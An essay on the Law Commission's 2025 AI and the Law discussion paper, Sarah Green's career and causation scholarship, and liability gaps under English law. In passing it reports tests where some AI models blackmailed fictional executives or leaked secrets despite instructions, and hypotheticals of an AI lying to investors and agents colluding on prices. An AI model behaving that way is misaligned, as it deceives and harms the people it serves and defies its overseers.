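# Sarah Green and the Law Commission's 2025 paper on AI liability gaps

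## Sarah Green, the Law Commission and the origins of the paper

The Law Commission is an independent public body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms. Parliament created it in 1965, after the then Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, complained that nobody in England had the job of keeping the law in good order. According to the Law Commission's *Inside Modern Law Reform* (2023), its statutory duty is to keep the law under review "with a view to its systematic development and reform". Its leaders are a Chair, who is a senior judge, and four Commissioners, each responsible for one field of law. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the justice system, appoints all five. The Ministry of Justice provides the core funding but has no part in the Commissioners' judgement.

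The Commission can only recommend changes to the law, often with a draft bill attached, and ministers and Parliament decide whether to act on them. Of the 262 reform reports in the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), 171 count as implemented in whole or in part.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) is a discussion paper of about thirty pages. The Commission published it on 31 July 2025, according to the trade news site PPC Land. It covers the problems that AI may cause in private law (disputes between people or companies), criminal law and public law (the legal control of public authorities). The Commission used the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

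The central worry is the liability gap, which arises when an AI system causes harm and no human or organisation is legally liable for it. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. Its maker tested it thoroughly, the shop that uses it followed the instructions, and nobody can work out why it swerved. The pedestrian cannot sue the robot, because it is not a legal person, and may be unable to show that anyone else did wrong. The Commission thinks such gaps are most likely when a system is both highly autonomous (able to pursue an objective with little or no human input, control or oversight) and highly adaptive (able to learn and so change its outputs over time). It does not claim that gaps are inevitable.

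Sarah Green, a scholar of commercial law and of tort, the law of civil wrongs, was the Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law until ten months before the 2025 paper came out. She had raised the question of responsibility for faulty software and biased algorithms as early as 2020, and by 2026 she was helping with a different text on liability for AI. The Commission does not name her anywhere in the 2025 paper, though her role and her other work make it easy to mistake the paper for hers.

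### The legal ideas behind the problem

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing foreseeable harm by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. A claimant must prove, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and caused the harm through that breach. The law requires reasonable care, not perfect safety. A driver who keeps to the speed limit, watches the road and still hits a child running out from behind a van has probably breached no duty, and in that case the child has no claim in negligence. English law has always left some victims uncompensated in this way, whether or not AI was involved.

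Causation has two parts. One is factual causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Lawyers often call this the but-for test. If a doctor carelessly sends home a patient who has swallowed poison and the patient dies, the carelessness is a factual cause of the death if prompt treatment would have saved him. It is not a cause if he was already past saving when he arrived, however careless the doctor was. The claimant therefore needs evidence both of what happened and of what would have happened otherwise.

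Liability requires legal causation as well as passing the but-for test, because almost any event has countless factual causes. Legal causation means that the harm is close enough to the conduct in law. If a motorist carelessly breaks a cyclist's leg, and lightning strikes the cyclist on the way out of hospital a week later, the motorist is a factual cause of both injuries, but no court would hold the motorist liable for the lightning injury. Judges ask whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the conduct, and whether an unconnected intervening cause broke the chain of causation.

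Strict liability is liability without proof of fault, though the claimant must still prove causation. The main example here is product liability, which Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes on producers and some suppliers of defective products. If a defect makes a kettle explode, its producer can be liable for the burns even after taking every reasonable precaution.

Legal personality is the status of holding rights and duties in law. A legal person can, for example, own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings have this status, and so do companies, which is why a customer can sue a firm without identifying the employee at fault. The law can also give it to other things, as New Zealand did in a form for the Whanganui River in 2017. The rights and duties depend on the holder, and a company does not have all those of a human being. AI systems have no legal personality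 at present, so anyone harmed by one must look for a person or organisation behind it and then satisfy the rules on fault and causation against that defendant.

### From software consultant to Commissioner

Green studied law and then industrial relations at Oxford in the late 1990s. She began her career as a software consultant at Accenture, took an intensive three-week coding course in Chicago and built websites for Sony's PlayStation 2. In *Smart law*, an interview for the barristers' magazine Counsel, she told the barrister Oliver Sanders (2020) that she had been "essentially a coder". She said her knowledge of coding was long out of date, but the job had left her with a grasp of its "logical architecture".

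Sarah Green was a lecturer at the University of Birmingham from 2001 to 2010, according to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2019-20* (2020). She then became Professor of the Law of Obligations (mainly contracts and civil wrongs) at Oxford, and later Professor of Private Law at Bristol. Her academic work includes a book on causation in negligence and writing on virtual currencies, wage theft and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically.

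Green was the Law Commission's Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law from 1 January 2020 until September 2024. Her projects included electronic trade documents, digital assets, smart contracts and arbitration, according to the Commission's notice *Professor Penney Lewis reappointed as Commissioner*, which also announced Green's departure. According to *About Sarah Green*, her profile on the website of the legal directory Chambers and Partners, she is now a law professor who also advises the law firm CMS and works from Newmans Row as an independent arbitrator, with a speciality in disputes about digital technology. Companies and public bodies consult her too, on how to adapt to changes in law and technology.

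### Who wrote the paper

Green's old post was vacant when the paper appeared. The Law Commission announced that her successor, Solène Rowan, a contract lawyer from King's College London, would start on 8 September 2025 (its later annual report puts her arrival a day earlier). The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) records that David Hertzell, a former Commissioner, had returned in the meantime as Senior Counsel to support the commercial and common law team. The post for property, family and trust law was also vacant, which left the Chair, Sir Peter Fraser, and two Commissioners, Penney Lewis for criminal law and Alison Young for public law, in office on the day of publication.

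The Law Commission attributes the paper to its staff. The lead lawyer was Michael Workman, whom the law firm Steptoe had seconded to the Commission. Laura Burgoyne managed the team, and Saiba Ahuja was its research assistant. Green is not among the seven other people the team thanked by name.

The Commission does not say when the work began, so she may have discussed the subject with colleagues before she left. But much of the writing must have come later. The text refers to research that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025 and to an agreement between the British government and OpenAI of 21 July 2025, so the team was still adding material ten days before publication.

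### What Green has said about AI

Green gave the interview in Counsel in March 2020, two months into her term, and it remains the fullest public record of her thinking on AI. She described a "wish list" of topics that the Commission might take up, including liability for malfunctioning software and the use of AI in recruitment and in disclosure (the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties hand over relevant documents). On recruitment, she cited studies by the Oxford Internet Institute, which had found that the historical data used to train selection algorithms can carry past discrimination into new decisions and entrench it. Sanders noted that the question of who is responsible then involves data collectors, software developers, employers and applicants. Five years later, the Commission's staff considered a similar range of potential defendants.

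Much of the conversation concerned *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal had decided the week before. The case arose from cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made, without human involvement, at prices far from the market rate. Green asked, among other things, how the law of agency might apply to such programs and how much weight a court should give to what their programmers knew. These questions concern contract more than injury, but they show that well before chatbots came into general use, she was dealing with a difficulty that recurs in the liability debate. A legal rule may depend on what somebody knew or intended, even though a machine took the step that matters.

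She had also started what she called an "AI and emerging tech incubator" for the whole Commission, which she hoped would become a standard stage of every project. It would be a resource and a forum where lawyers from any team could consider how emerging technology might create problems for their proposals or help solve them. She pointed out that colleagues were already dealing with cyber-crime and automated vehicles. The plan drew on a remark by Bill Gates that she liked to quote, that people overestimate how much will change in the next two years and underestimate how much will change in the next ten.

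It is unclear what became of the incubator, and no record links it to the 2025 paper. The Commission's interest in AI did not depend on it. In the 2019-20 annual report, the then Chair, Sir Nicholas Green, had already listed the rapid spread of AI through industry and government among the challenges ahead, along with Brexit and the COVID-19 pandemic.

Green's next known remark on AI came on 4 May 2023, when she was a commentator at an Oxford colloquium. The legal philosopher Gerald Postema argued there against putting AI in the place of legal decision-makers. He said that a language model calculates and predicts rather than deliberating as a judge does, has no sense of mercy or common sense, and cannot be held accountable as a judge can. Green wondered whether disputes between commercial parties might suit AI tools better than other areas of law, because such parties often care more about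 efficiency and predictability than about empathy. Konrad Ksiazek, a doctoral student, paraphrased her remark in a single sentence in *AI in the Law or AI in the Place of Law?*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which is weak evidence of a settled view. If the summary is accurate, she was open to a larger role for AI in at least one area of law.

Since leaving the Commission she has sat on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce consulted on a draft statement about liability for AI harms in January and February 2026 and later published a final version. A six-person team drafted it in consultation with a wider group of eight experts. According to a list published by the barristers' chambers 5RB, that wider group included both Green and Michael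 Workman, the lead lawyer of the 2025 paper. This documented connection between them dates from after the paper. Because the statement is a collective work, nobody can safely attribute a particular passage to her. No public comment by Green on the discussion paper has been found.

### What the Commission wanted from the paper

In a full law reform project, the Commission defines the scope, consults the public on provisional proposals, analyses the responses and settles its final recommendations, usually with a draft bill. The discussion paper comes before all of these stages. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the Law Commission's accompanying announcement, describes the paper's aims as raising awareness of the legal issues, prompting wider discussion and taking a step towards "identifying those areas most in need of law reform". The paper is "intentionally high-level" and makes no proposals.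 It ends by discussing legal personality for AI but does not recommend it.

The Law Commission's case for starting the discussion early is partly economic. If nobody knows who would be liable, a business may struggle to buy insurance, and without it a useful project may never begin. If the project goes ahead uninsured and someone gets hurt, the victim may go without help or have to rely on public money. Uncertainty can cause these problems even if the courts would eventually have found somebody liable.

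Sir Peter Fraser said that the law must evolve to be "up to the task" of the changes AI brings, and spoke of future reform "where it is required". That qualification fits the paper, in which the Commission expected existing law to cope with some of the problems but not others, and left open which. The Commission had touched on AI before, in its 2022 reports on automated vehicles and on intimate image abuse, the second of which dealt with deepfakes. It was also working on a project on autonomy in aviation and had yet to begin a planned review of product liability.

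Those projects each concern one technology or one branch of law, but the team arranged the discussion paper by the features of AI that cause difficulty: autonomy and adaptiveness, how people interact with and rely on AI, and training and data. The team discusses liability gaps mainly under autonomy and adaptiveness.

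## How the paper says AI could cause harm with nobody liable

The Law Commission team based its account on autonomy and adaptiveness because these features set modern AI apart from older software. For much of the twentieth century, AI developers wrote the rules themselves. The same input gave the same output, and if a program went wrong, an expert could in principle trace the fault to a rule and the rule to its author. Machine learning systems instead develop their own methods from data. The Commission gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which once used a strategy nobody had taught it to make a move that expert observers took for a mistake but that later proved good. When a product that develops its own methods hurts someone, the link between the harm and any human decision is weaker.

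The difficulty grows with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent that books a holiday might haggle with the hotel's agent over the price of a room. The Commission points out that the agents of two competing firms might also collude on prices without either firm's knowledge. The UKJT later also started from autonomy, which it identified as the key novel characteristic of AI, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*.

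### The robot and the infant

The Commission's main example in negligence is a domestic robot that cleans and does minor repairs without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and they followed every applicable standard. It never harmed anyone in an enormous number of tests. One of the robots then injures an infant while cleaning a customer's home, and nobody knows why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

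If the family sues, the makers could argue that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable, since years of testing showed no sign of it. The Commission thinks this argument faces a serious difficulty, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable in law and the makers need not have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen. A machine that shares a floor with a baby could foreseeably hurt the baby somehow.

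The claim may still fail, because the family must also prove a breach of duty. Makers who took every reasonable precaution have not breached their duty of care, even if the injury was foreseeable. The gap in this example therefore comes mostly from the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and less from the robot's unexplained behaviour.

It matters more for factual causation. Even if the family found a lapse, such as a failure to test the robot around crawling infants, they would still have to show that better testing would probably have prevented this injury. That is hard when nobody can say what went wrong. The makers might also argue that the robot's unpredicted behaviour was an intervening cause.

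The Commission also raises the opposite worry, that foreseeability could become too easy to prove. If everyone knows that autonomous systems do surprising things, perhaps every harm they cause is foreseeable, and the test no longer filters out any claims. Research the Commission cites on another point supports this concern. In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests of 16 AI models in a simulated company, in which some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets to competitors, even when told not to. A developer who knows of such results could hardly claim that misconduct by an AI agent was unforeseeable. The dispute would then be almost entirely about breach, and about which precautions are reasonable against a danger that is well known but poorly defined.

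The example covers only negligence. Because the robot is a physical product, the family might also have a product liability claim. The Commission doubts that product liability law covers software sold on its own.

### The investors and the false statements

Most criminal offences require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. In the Commission's example, a company hands all its communications with investors to an autonomous AI system. The system learns that people are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's products, so it does. No employee reads the messages before they go out.

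Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to make a materially false or misleading statement, either knowing that it is false or misleading or being reckless about whether it is. The speaker must also intend to induce someone to enter into certain kinds of investment agreement (or take certain related steps), or be reckless about whether the statement may do so. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

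The Commission assumes for the sake of argument that the company "made" the statements. It is then hard to prove that the company knew they were false, because nobody there had read them. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. The company knew the system was writing to investors, but it did not know of any particular falsehood. If the system's developers had trained and tested it carefully, managers may never have foreseen that it would make false statements, or may have thought the chance so small that it was reasonable to go ahead. In that case nobody has committed the offence, even though investors signed agreements because of the false statements.

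The argument about recklessness is open to doubt. In its discussion of lawyers, the Commission itself says it is well known that AI systems produce false information. A company that sends investors many messages that nobody has read would struggle to convince a jury it had never considered that some might be false. But prosecutors would have to prove that someone had the risk in mind, because carelessness is not enough.

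A company has no mind of its own, so a court has to attribute a person's state of mind to it. Traditionally, that person had to represent the company's "directing mind and will". According to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*, Parliament relaxed this test for economic crimes from 26 December 2023, so that a company could be liable if a senior manager committed the offence. Section 89 was on the list of economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since the Commission's paper, Parliament has extended the senior manager test to all offences through section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. That section came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, points out that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures in place.

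These changes make companies easier to convict, but they do little for the investors in this example, because a senior manager must still have committed the offence and no manager knew about the lies. The separate offences of failing to prevent bribery or fraud have a similar limit, since they require a crime by an employee or another person connected with the company.

Some private claims also depend on what a person knew. For example, someone who receives trust property is liable for "knowing receipt" only if they knew it came to them through a breach of trust or a similar duty. If an AI system handled the transfer and no human looked at it, a claimant may have trouble showing that anybody knew.

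### The patient and the supply chain

The robot's maker and the investors' company are obvious defendants, but the Commission's third example has more possible defendants. A hospital hires a contractor to supply an AI system that will help diagnose patients. The contractor starts from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that its developer lets other firms adapt, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further for a particular task. The hospital prepares the fine-tuning data with help from a specialist data company, and a software firm builds the program around the model. After testing, the hospital's doctors begin to use the system.

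Suppose the system misses a tumour and the patient sues. The hospital probably owes the patient a duty of care, but it has not breached that duty if its staff used the system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably. Someone further back in the chain may have been careless, but the Commission finds it unclear who there owes the patient a duty of care. To decide whether a defendant owes one, courts consider how closely it was connected to the victim and how far it could have controlled or prevented the harm. The hospital treats the patient directly and can stop using the system, but it had little say in the design. The data company has no contact with the patient, yet its choices may have affected every diagnosis.

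Courts have dealt with distant manufacturers before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could owe her a duty of care although she had no contract with it. The Commission accepts that existing law may identify the right defendants for AI too. But a sealed bottle reaches the drinker as it left the factory, whereas other firms retrain a foundation model and build it into products that its developer may know nothing about. The hospital or its contractor may even retrain the system after doctors have started using it. The firms may also be in several countries, which makes them harder to sue.

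### Opacity and the problem of proof

Even a patient who knows whom to sue may need to prove why the system produced the wrong answer. That is likely to require an expensive expert witness, who may need technical details that the developer protects as trade secrets. The Commission classes these obstacles as practical rather than strictly legal, but they leave a patient who cannot afford the evidence in the same position as one with no claim.

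Some systems are opaque only because their developers keep the method secret. In the American case *State v Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had sentenced an offender partly on the basis of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimated how likely he was to commit another crime. The program's method was a trade secret, and the offender argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because the program used public data and his own answers, and partly because the score was not the only factor in the sentence. Justice Abrahamson noted that people had routinely asked the developers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

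A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, perhaps to a few experts under a duty of confidence. Disclosure does not solve the problem of complexity, because a developer might hand over everything it has and still be unable to explain a particular output. Asking the system for its reasons may not help, because the answer is another output of the same process and may be wrong. The Commission quoted Anthropic's admission that nobody really knows how large language models work internally.

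A doctor can give reasons for her decision, which a lawyer can test against her notes and the rest of the evidence, but an AI system's stated reasons are a much weaker guide to how it reached its answer. The Commission mentions in its notes that some academics think critics of opaque AI apply a double standard, since nobody explains a doctor's mistake by pointing to the neurons in her brain. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a full technical account of every output, but it overlooks the difference in how well their reasons can be tested.

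Opacity is a particular problem when a public authority uses AI, because public law regulates how officials reach decisions as well as what they decide. Officials must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. In a spousal visa application, for example, the state of the couple's relationship is relevant but the applicant's hair colour is not. A human official can say which factors she considered. If an AI system made the decision, or made a recommendation that the official adopted, the authority may be unable to show which factors affected the result, and it is especially hard to show that an irrelevant factor did not. The authority may also be unable to give adequate reasons where the law requires them.

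The applicant can still challenge the authority in court, so this is not quite a liability gap. When nobody can explain the decision, the authority is protected if the applicant has to prove that hair colour counted against her, but it may lose if it has to justify the decision. The team cites a 2018 case in which the Legal Aid Agency refused to disclose the calculator behind an offer of lawyers' fees. The High Court found that the agency had breached its duty of transparency and clarity.

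### When people rely on AI

Lawyers who cite invented cases present the simplest problem of reliance on AI. They ask a language model for research or a draft, and it supplies convincing but fictitious case names, citations and even quotations. The High Court dealt with two instances together in *Ayinde* (2025). The Commission has no doubt that the lawyers are responsible. They have a duty not to mislead the court, and they can easily check whether a case exists. A lawyer who fails to check will almost certainly breach professional rules, and may be liable for negligence or even contempt of court.

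A doctor often has no such easy check. An AI system might diagnose a tumour and recommend chemotherapy when the doctor disagrees. If such systems are usually better than doctors at reading the scans, she might breach her duty by overriding the recommendation. But if she follows it, she might harm the patient through a mistake she had no reason to suspect. The Commission also describes a case in which biased training data leads to harm even though everyone seems to have acted reasonably, since the developer had tested the system fully and its users had relied on it sensibly.

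To show that AI can outperform doctors, the team gave figures in a footnote that appear to be wrong. Citing a 2023 version of a study by four American researchers, it said that an AI system had correctly diagnosed 92% of chest X-ray cases, compared with 74% for radiologists working alone and 72% for radiologists with AI assistance. In the main results of the latest version, however, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists made the right decision 73.2% of the time, judged against the combined opinion of five experts, and the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

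The footnote's figures look more like those from a separate trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had a median score of 92% working alone. Doctors scored 74% without it and 76% with it, so the footnote's 72% does not match this trial either. The trial tested 50 general and emergency doctors, none of them radiologists, on written case descriptions. It scored the quality of their reasoning, not the share of cases they diagnosed correctly.

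In their X-ray study, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average. Accuracy rose when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone. If they are right, legally requiring a doctor to review every AI diagnosis might do little for patients.

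More recent evidence from breast screening is more favourable to doctors working with AI. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (The Lancet, January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. What counts as reasonable reliance may therefore differ between medical tasks, and a court would need evidence about the particular system and how doctors used it.

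Public officials also have a duty not to "fetter their discretion", which means they must consider each case individually and not apply a policy mechanically. An official who approves whatever an AI system recommends has in effect handed her discretion to it, even though her name is on the decision. This can happen gradually, because people tend to monitor a system less closely as it improves and to trust it over other sources of information. The Commission points to Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government used an automated tool to assess and recover welfare debts. The scheme was unlawful and caused serious harm. The Commission does not say how much human oversight is enough, or whether the courts, regulators' guidance or a comprehensive statute should decide.

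It also discusses copyright in training material, data protection, and the discrimination that can result from biased data.

### How far the Commission takes the argument

The Commission presents its examples only as possible gaps. It finds gaps hard to predict because AI has so many possible uses, and much depends on the facts and the type of harm. A court might well find that the robot's makers should have done more testing, or that the data company owed the patient a duty of care.

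The paper does not assume that every liability gap needs filling. The law already leaves some victims of human conduct without compensation, and some harmful conduct is not a crime. The crucial question for the Commission is whether a gap is unsatisfactory given the reasons for imposing liability. If the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution, the infant's family is in much the same position as the family of a child who runs out in front of a careful driver. Anyone who thinks only the first family should be compensated has to explain the difference. One possible reason is that a manufacturer is better placed to reduce the risk and insure against it, which the Commission gives as part of the rationale for product liability.

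That reasoning does not easily apply to criminal law, which punishes people rather than just spreading the cost of accidents. In a footnote to the investor example, the Commission cites *Don't Panic*, a 2021 chapter by the legal scholar M. Dsouza, for the view that criminal law already has the resources to cope with AI, at least in the medium term. The Commission does not say whether it agrees.

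## The case that existing law can adapt

Dsouza is confident in criminal law, and the similar case for private law is more developed. Judges in negligence cases ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. That standard has been broad enough to cover ginger beer, asbestos and computer software, and judges extend earlier decisions by analogy when something new comes along. They can also wait for a real accident and hear evidence about it, while legislators have to guess what AI will look like in five years. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main law for developers of foundation models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. If developers had to pay for every accident however careful they were, they might hold back a model that does more good than harm. Ramakrishnan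 concedes that legal scholars writing on AI have mostly been hostile to negligence.

Green's scholarship bears on causation, where opacity causes claimants the most trouble.

### The Necessary Breach Analysis

In her book *Causation in Negligence* (2015), Green argued that a single practical method, which she called the Necessary Breach Analysis, could replace the many special tests that courts had devised for hard cases. Chan (2015) describes the method's two stages in *Causation in Negligence by Sarah Green*, a review for the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies.

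At stage one, the court considers all the breaches of duty together and asks whether a breach probably changed the normal course of events, so that the claimant suffered damage she would not otherwise have suffered at that time. At stage two, it considers each defendant separately and asks whether the effect of that defendant's breach was still "operative" when the damage occurred. The effect is no longer operative if, for instance, a later event has ended it. The damage must also be of a reasonably foreseeable type. Stage two therefore covers most of what lawyers call legal causation. Green thought it inefficient to trace physical causes that would turn out to have no legal relevance.

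Suppose two careless hunters fire at the same moment and each bullet would have killed the victim. Under the ordinary but-for test, each hunter can say that the victim would have died anyway. Both hunters are liable under Green's method, because the victim would have lived if nobody had breached a duty and both bullets were operative. If somebody had also poisoned the victim's flask but he died before drinking from it, the poison was never operative, so the poisoner did not cause the death.

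Green used the same method to explain cases about "material contribution". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill after breathing silica dust from two sources. His employer could not have prevented the dust from one source but had carelessly failed to extract the dust from the other. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from the second source had contributed materially to the disease. Green asks whether the employer's breach was necessary for the injury as it occurred. A breach could be necessary because it helped cause an indivisible injury, or because it caused part of an injury that comes in degrees. A defendant is liable only for the difference its breach made.

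Cases about a "material increase in risk" are harder. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove scientifically whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable because it had materially increased the risk, a rule now known as the *Fairchild* exception. Green reached the same result because it was clear that somebody's breach had caused the disease.

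Where some of the possible causes were innocent, Green reasoned that a breach probably made the difference only if the careless sources outnumbered the innocent ones. She therefore rejected the decisions for the claimants in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972) and *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), which each involved one careless source and one innocent one.

Chan found this counting too mechanical. If a man breathes asbestos from three careless sources and two innocent ones, counting them doesn't show how much each contributed, and a single speck may have been enough to cause the disease. In *Sienkiewicz*, the count would be a tie, although the employer's asbestos had raised the victim's risk by only about 18%. Chan would limit the method to cases where every source was a breach.

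Chan also objected to Green's treatment of *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a surgeon failed to warn a patient about a small risk of the operation and the risk materialised. If warned, she would have postponed the operation, but she might have run the same risk later. Green thought the claim satisfied her test. Chan replied that this makes the surgeon liable for denying the patient a choice, which is a different wrong from causing her injury.

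### The method applied to the robot

Green did not devise her method for AI, and applying it here to the Commission's domestic robot is an illustration, not her own view. Suppose the family proves that the makers carelessly failed to test the robot around crawling infants. Such tests would probably have exposed the fault if the robot mistook the child for rubbish, but they might have found nothing if it calculated that the house would stay cleaner without the child's messes. The first explanation depends on the breach, the second does not, and there is no way to weigh them, so the family fails at stage one. Stage two would have been easier, because the robot's unexpected behaviour hardly cancels the effect of failing to test for such behaviour.

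The family does better if two firms were careless. For example, one might have supplied a camera that could not detect small children, while the other trained the robot only on pictures of adults, and either mistake alone would have led to the injury. Under the ordinary but-for test, each firm could blame the other, but Green's method makes both liable, like the hunters. Her approach therefore helps victims when several careless parties blame one another. It does little for a family when only one party is suspected and the accident is unexplained. In that situation it is stricter than *McGhee* and *Sienkiewicz*, which courts can still follow.

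### Green's record at the Law Commission

As Commissioner, Green led a team that repeatedly had to decide whether a new technology needed a new statute. The Commissioners publish collectively, so the conclusions are the Commission's rather than hers alone.

In *Smart legal contracts* (2021), the Law Commission advised the government that existing law could deal with contracts in which a computer program defines or performs some or all of the obligations. It saw no need for legislation, though the courts might have to develop some rules gradually. For example, a judge interprets an ordinary contract by asking what a reasonable person would understand the words to mean. For a term written in code, the Commission suggested asking what it would mean to a reasonable person who understood code.

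The Commission reached a different conclusion on electronic trade documents. Whoever possesses a bill of lading, a document used in shipping, can claim the cargo. But English courts had treated possession as possible only for tangible things, so nobody could legally possess an electronic bill, however secure. The Commission's 2022 report included draft legislation that led to the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023. The Act, which has only seven sections, allows people to possess an electronic document if a reliable system ensures, among other things, that no two people can control it independently at the same time.

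The courts had largely adapted property law to digital assets before Parliament legislated. Judges had treated cryptocurrency as property, but a judicial remark from 1885 still cast doubt on this by dividing personal property into only two kinds: things a person can physically possess and rights a person can enforce in court. The Commission's 2023 report recommended a statute to remove the doubt while leaving the courts to develop the details. Parliament did this in one operative section of the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which allows a thing to be property even if it belongs to neither kind.

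This record supports judging case by case whether the common law can adapt, rather than assuming that it will. The Commission left the law to judges when they only had to apply a broad standard to new facts. When an established rule stood in the way, it asked Parliament to do little more than remove the obstacle. The standard of reasonable care for AI looks like the smart contracts problem. The exclusion of pure software from product liability is more like the bill of lading, because it depends on a limit that judges may be unable to remove.

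### What the programmer knew

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore case that Green discussed in her interview, shows how courts adapt the law and how they can disagree about it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using a computer program. After a fault in Quoine's systems, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders who bought the ether were mistaken about the price. Such a mistake can make a contract void if the other party knew about it, but no human at B2C2 had been watching the trades.

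The majority of the Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer, at any time from writing the program until the trades took place, had realised that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. He had set the extreme price as a precaution in case market data ran short, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked how a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have viewed the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them. Both approaches adapted an old rule to new facts but produced opposite results, so a flexible law can be hard to predict until a court has chosen between the possible adaptations.

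The majority also relied on the programs being deterministic, so that they did only what their programmers had told them to. The developer of a machine learning system may never have thought about the output in dispute. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the UKJT, citing *Quoine*, suggests courts will in such cases examine the data that developers used to train the software and test its outputs. This is a sensible way to decide whether developers took reasonable care, but it is less useful in claims that require actual knowledge, such as knowing receipt.

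### The taskforce's statement

The UKJT made the most detailed case for existing law in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published on 7 July 2026. Lavy, Munden and other barristers drafted the statement and consulted an expert group that included Green and Michael Workman.

The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, under the private law of England and Wales. Whittaker, another member of the expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it leaves out data protection, intellectual property and AI use by public authorities, among other things. The drafters aimed to describe what the law is, not what it should be. The statement does not bind any court, but the English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal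 Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs do not follow predictably from inputs, its reasoning is opaque and users have limited control over the result. The definition omits adaptiveness, which the Law Commission treated as a separate source of difficulty. The taskforce's January draft excluded rule-based automation, according to Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026), so the trading programs in *Quoine* would probably not count as AI.

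AI has no legal personality, so the Law Commission starts from the premise that only the people and organisations behind it can be liable. For the same reason, no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee's wrongs, but an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

The UKJT expects contracts to settle most questions of liability between firms in the same supply chain. Someone outside those contracts, such as an injured pedestrian, will usually have to rely on the law of negligence.

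### Who in the supply chain owes a duty

The UKJT thinks that careless users of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a specialised application may also owe a duty of care to the people it affects. For example, the developer of a tool that reads medical scans may owe this duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. Foundation model developers are less exposed to liability because other firms can use their models in so many ways that it may be difficult to show that a particular use was foreseeable.

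A developer who issues updates to deal with risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out that this could discourage developers from fixing problems, but argues that the danger of being sued for not fixing them is probably a stronger incentive to fix them.

Developers are unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent misuse that they should have prevented. The UKJT compares them with knife manufacturers, who know that some customers may commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misusing an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misusing a knife.

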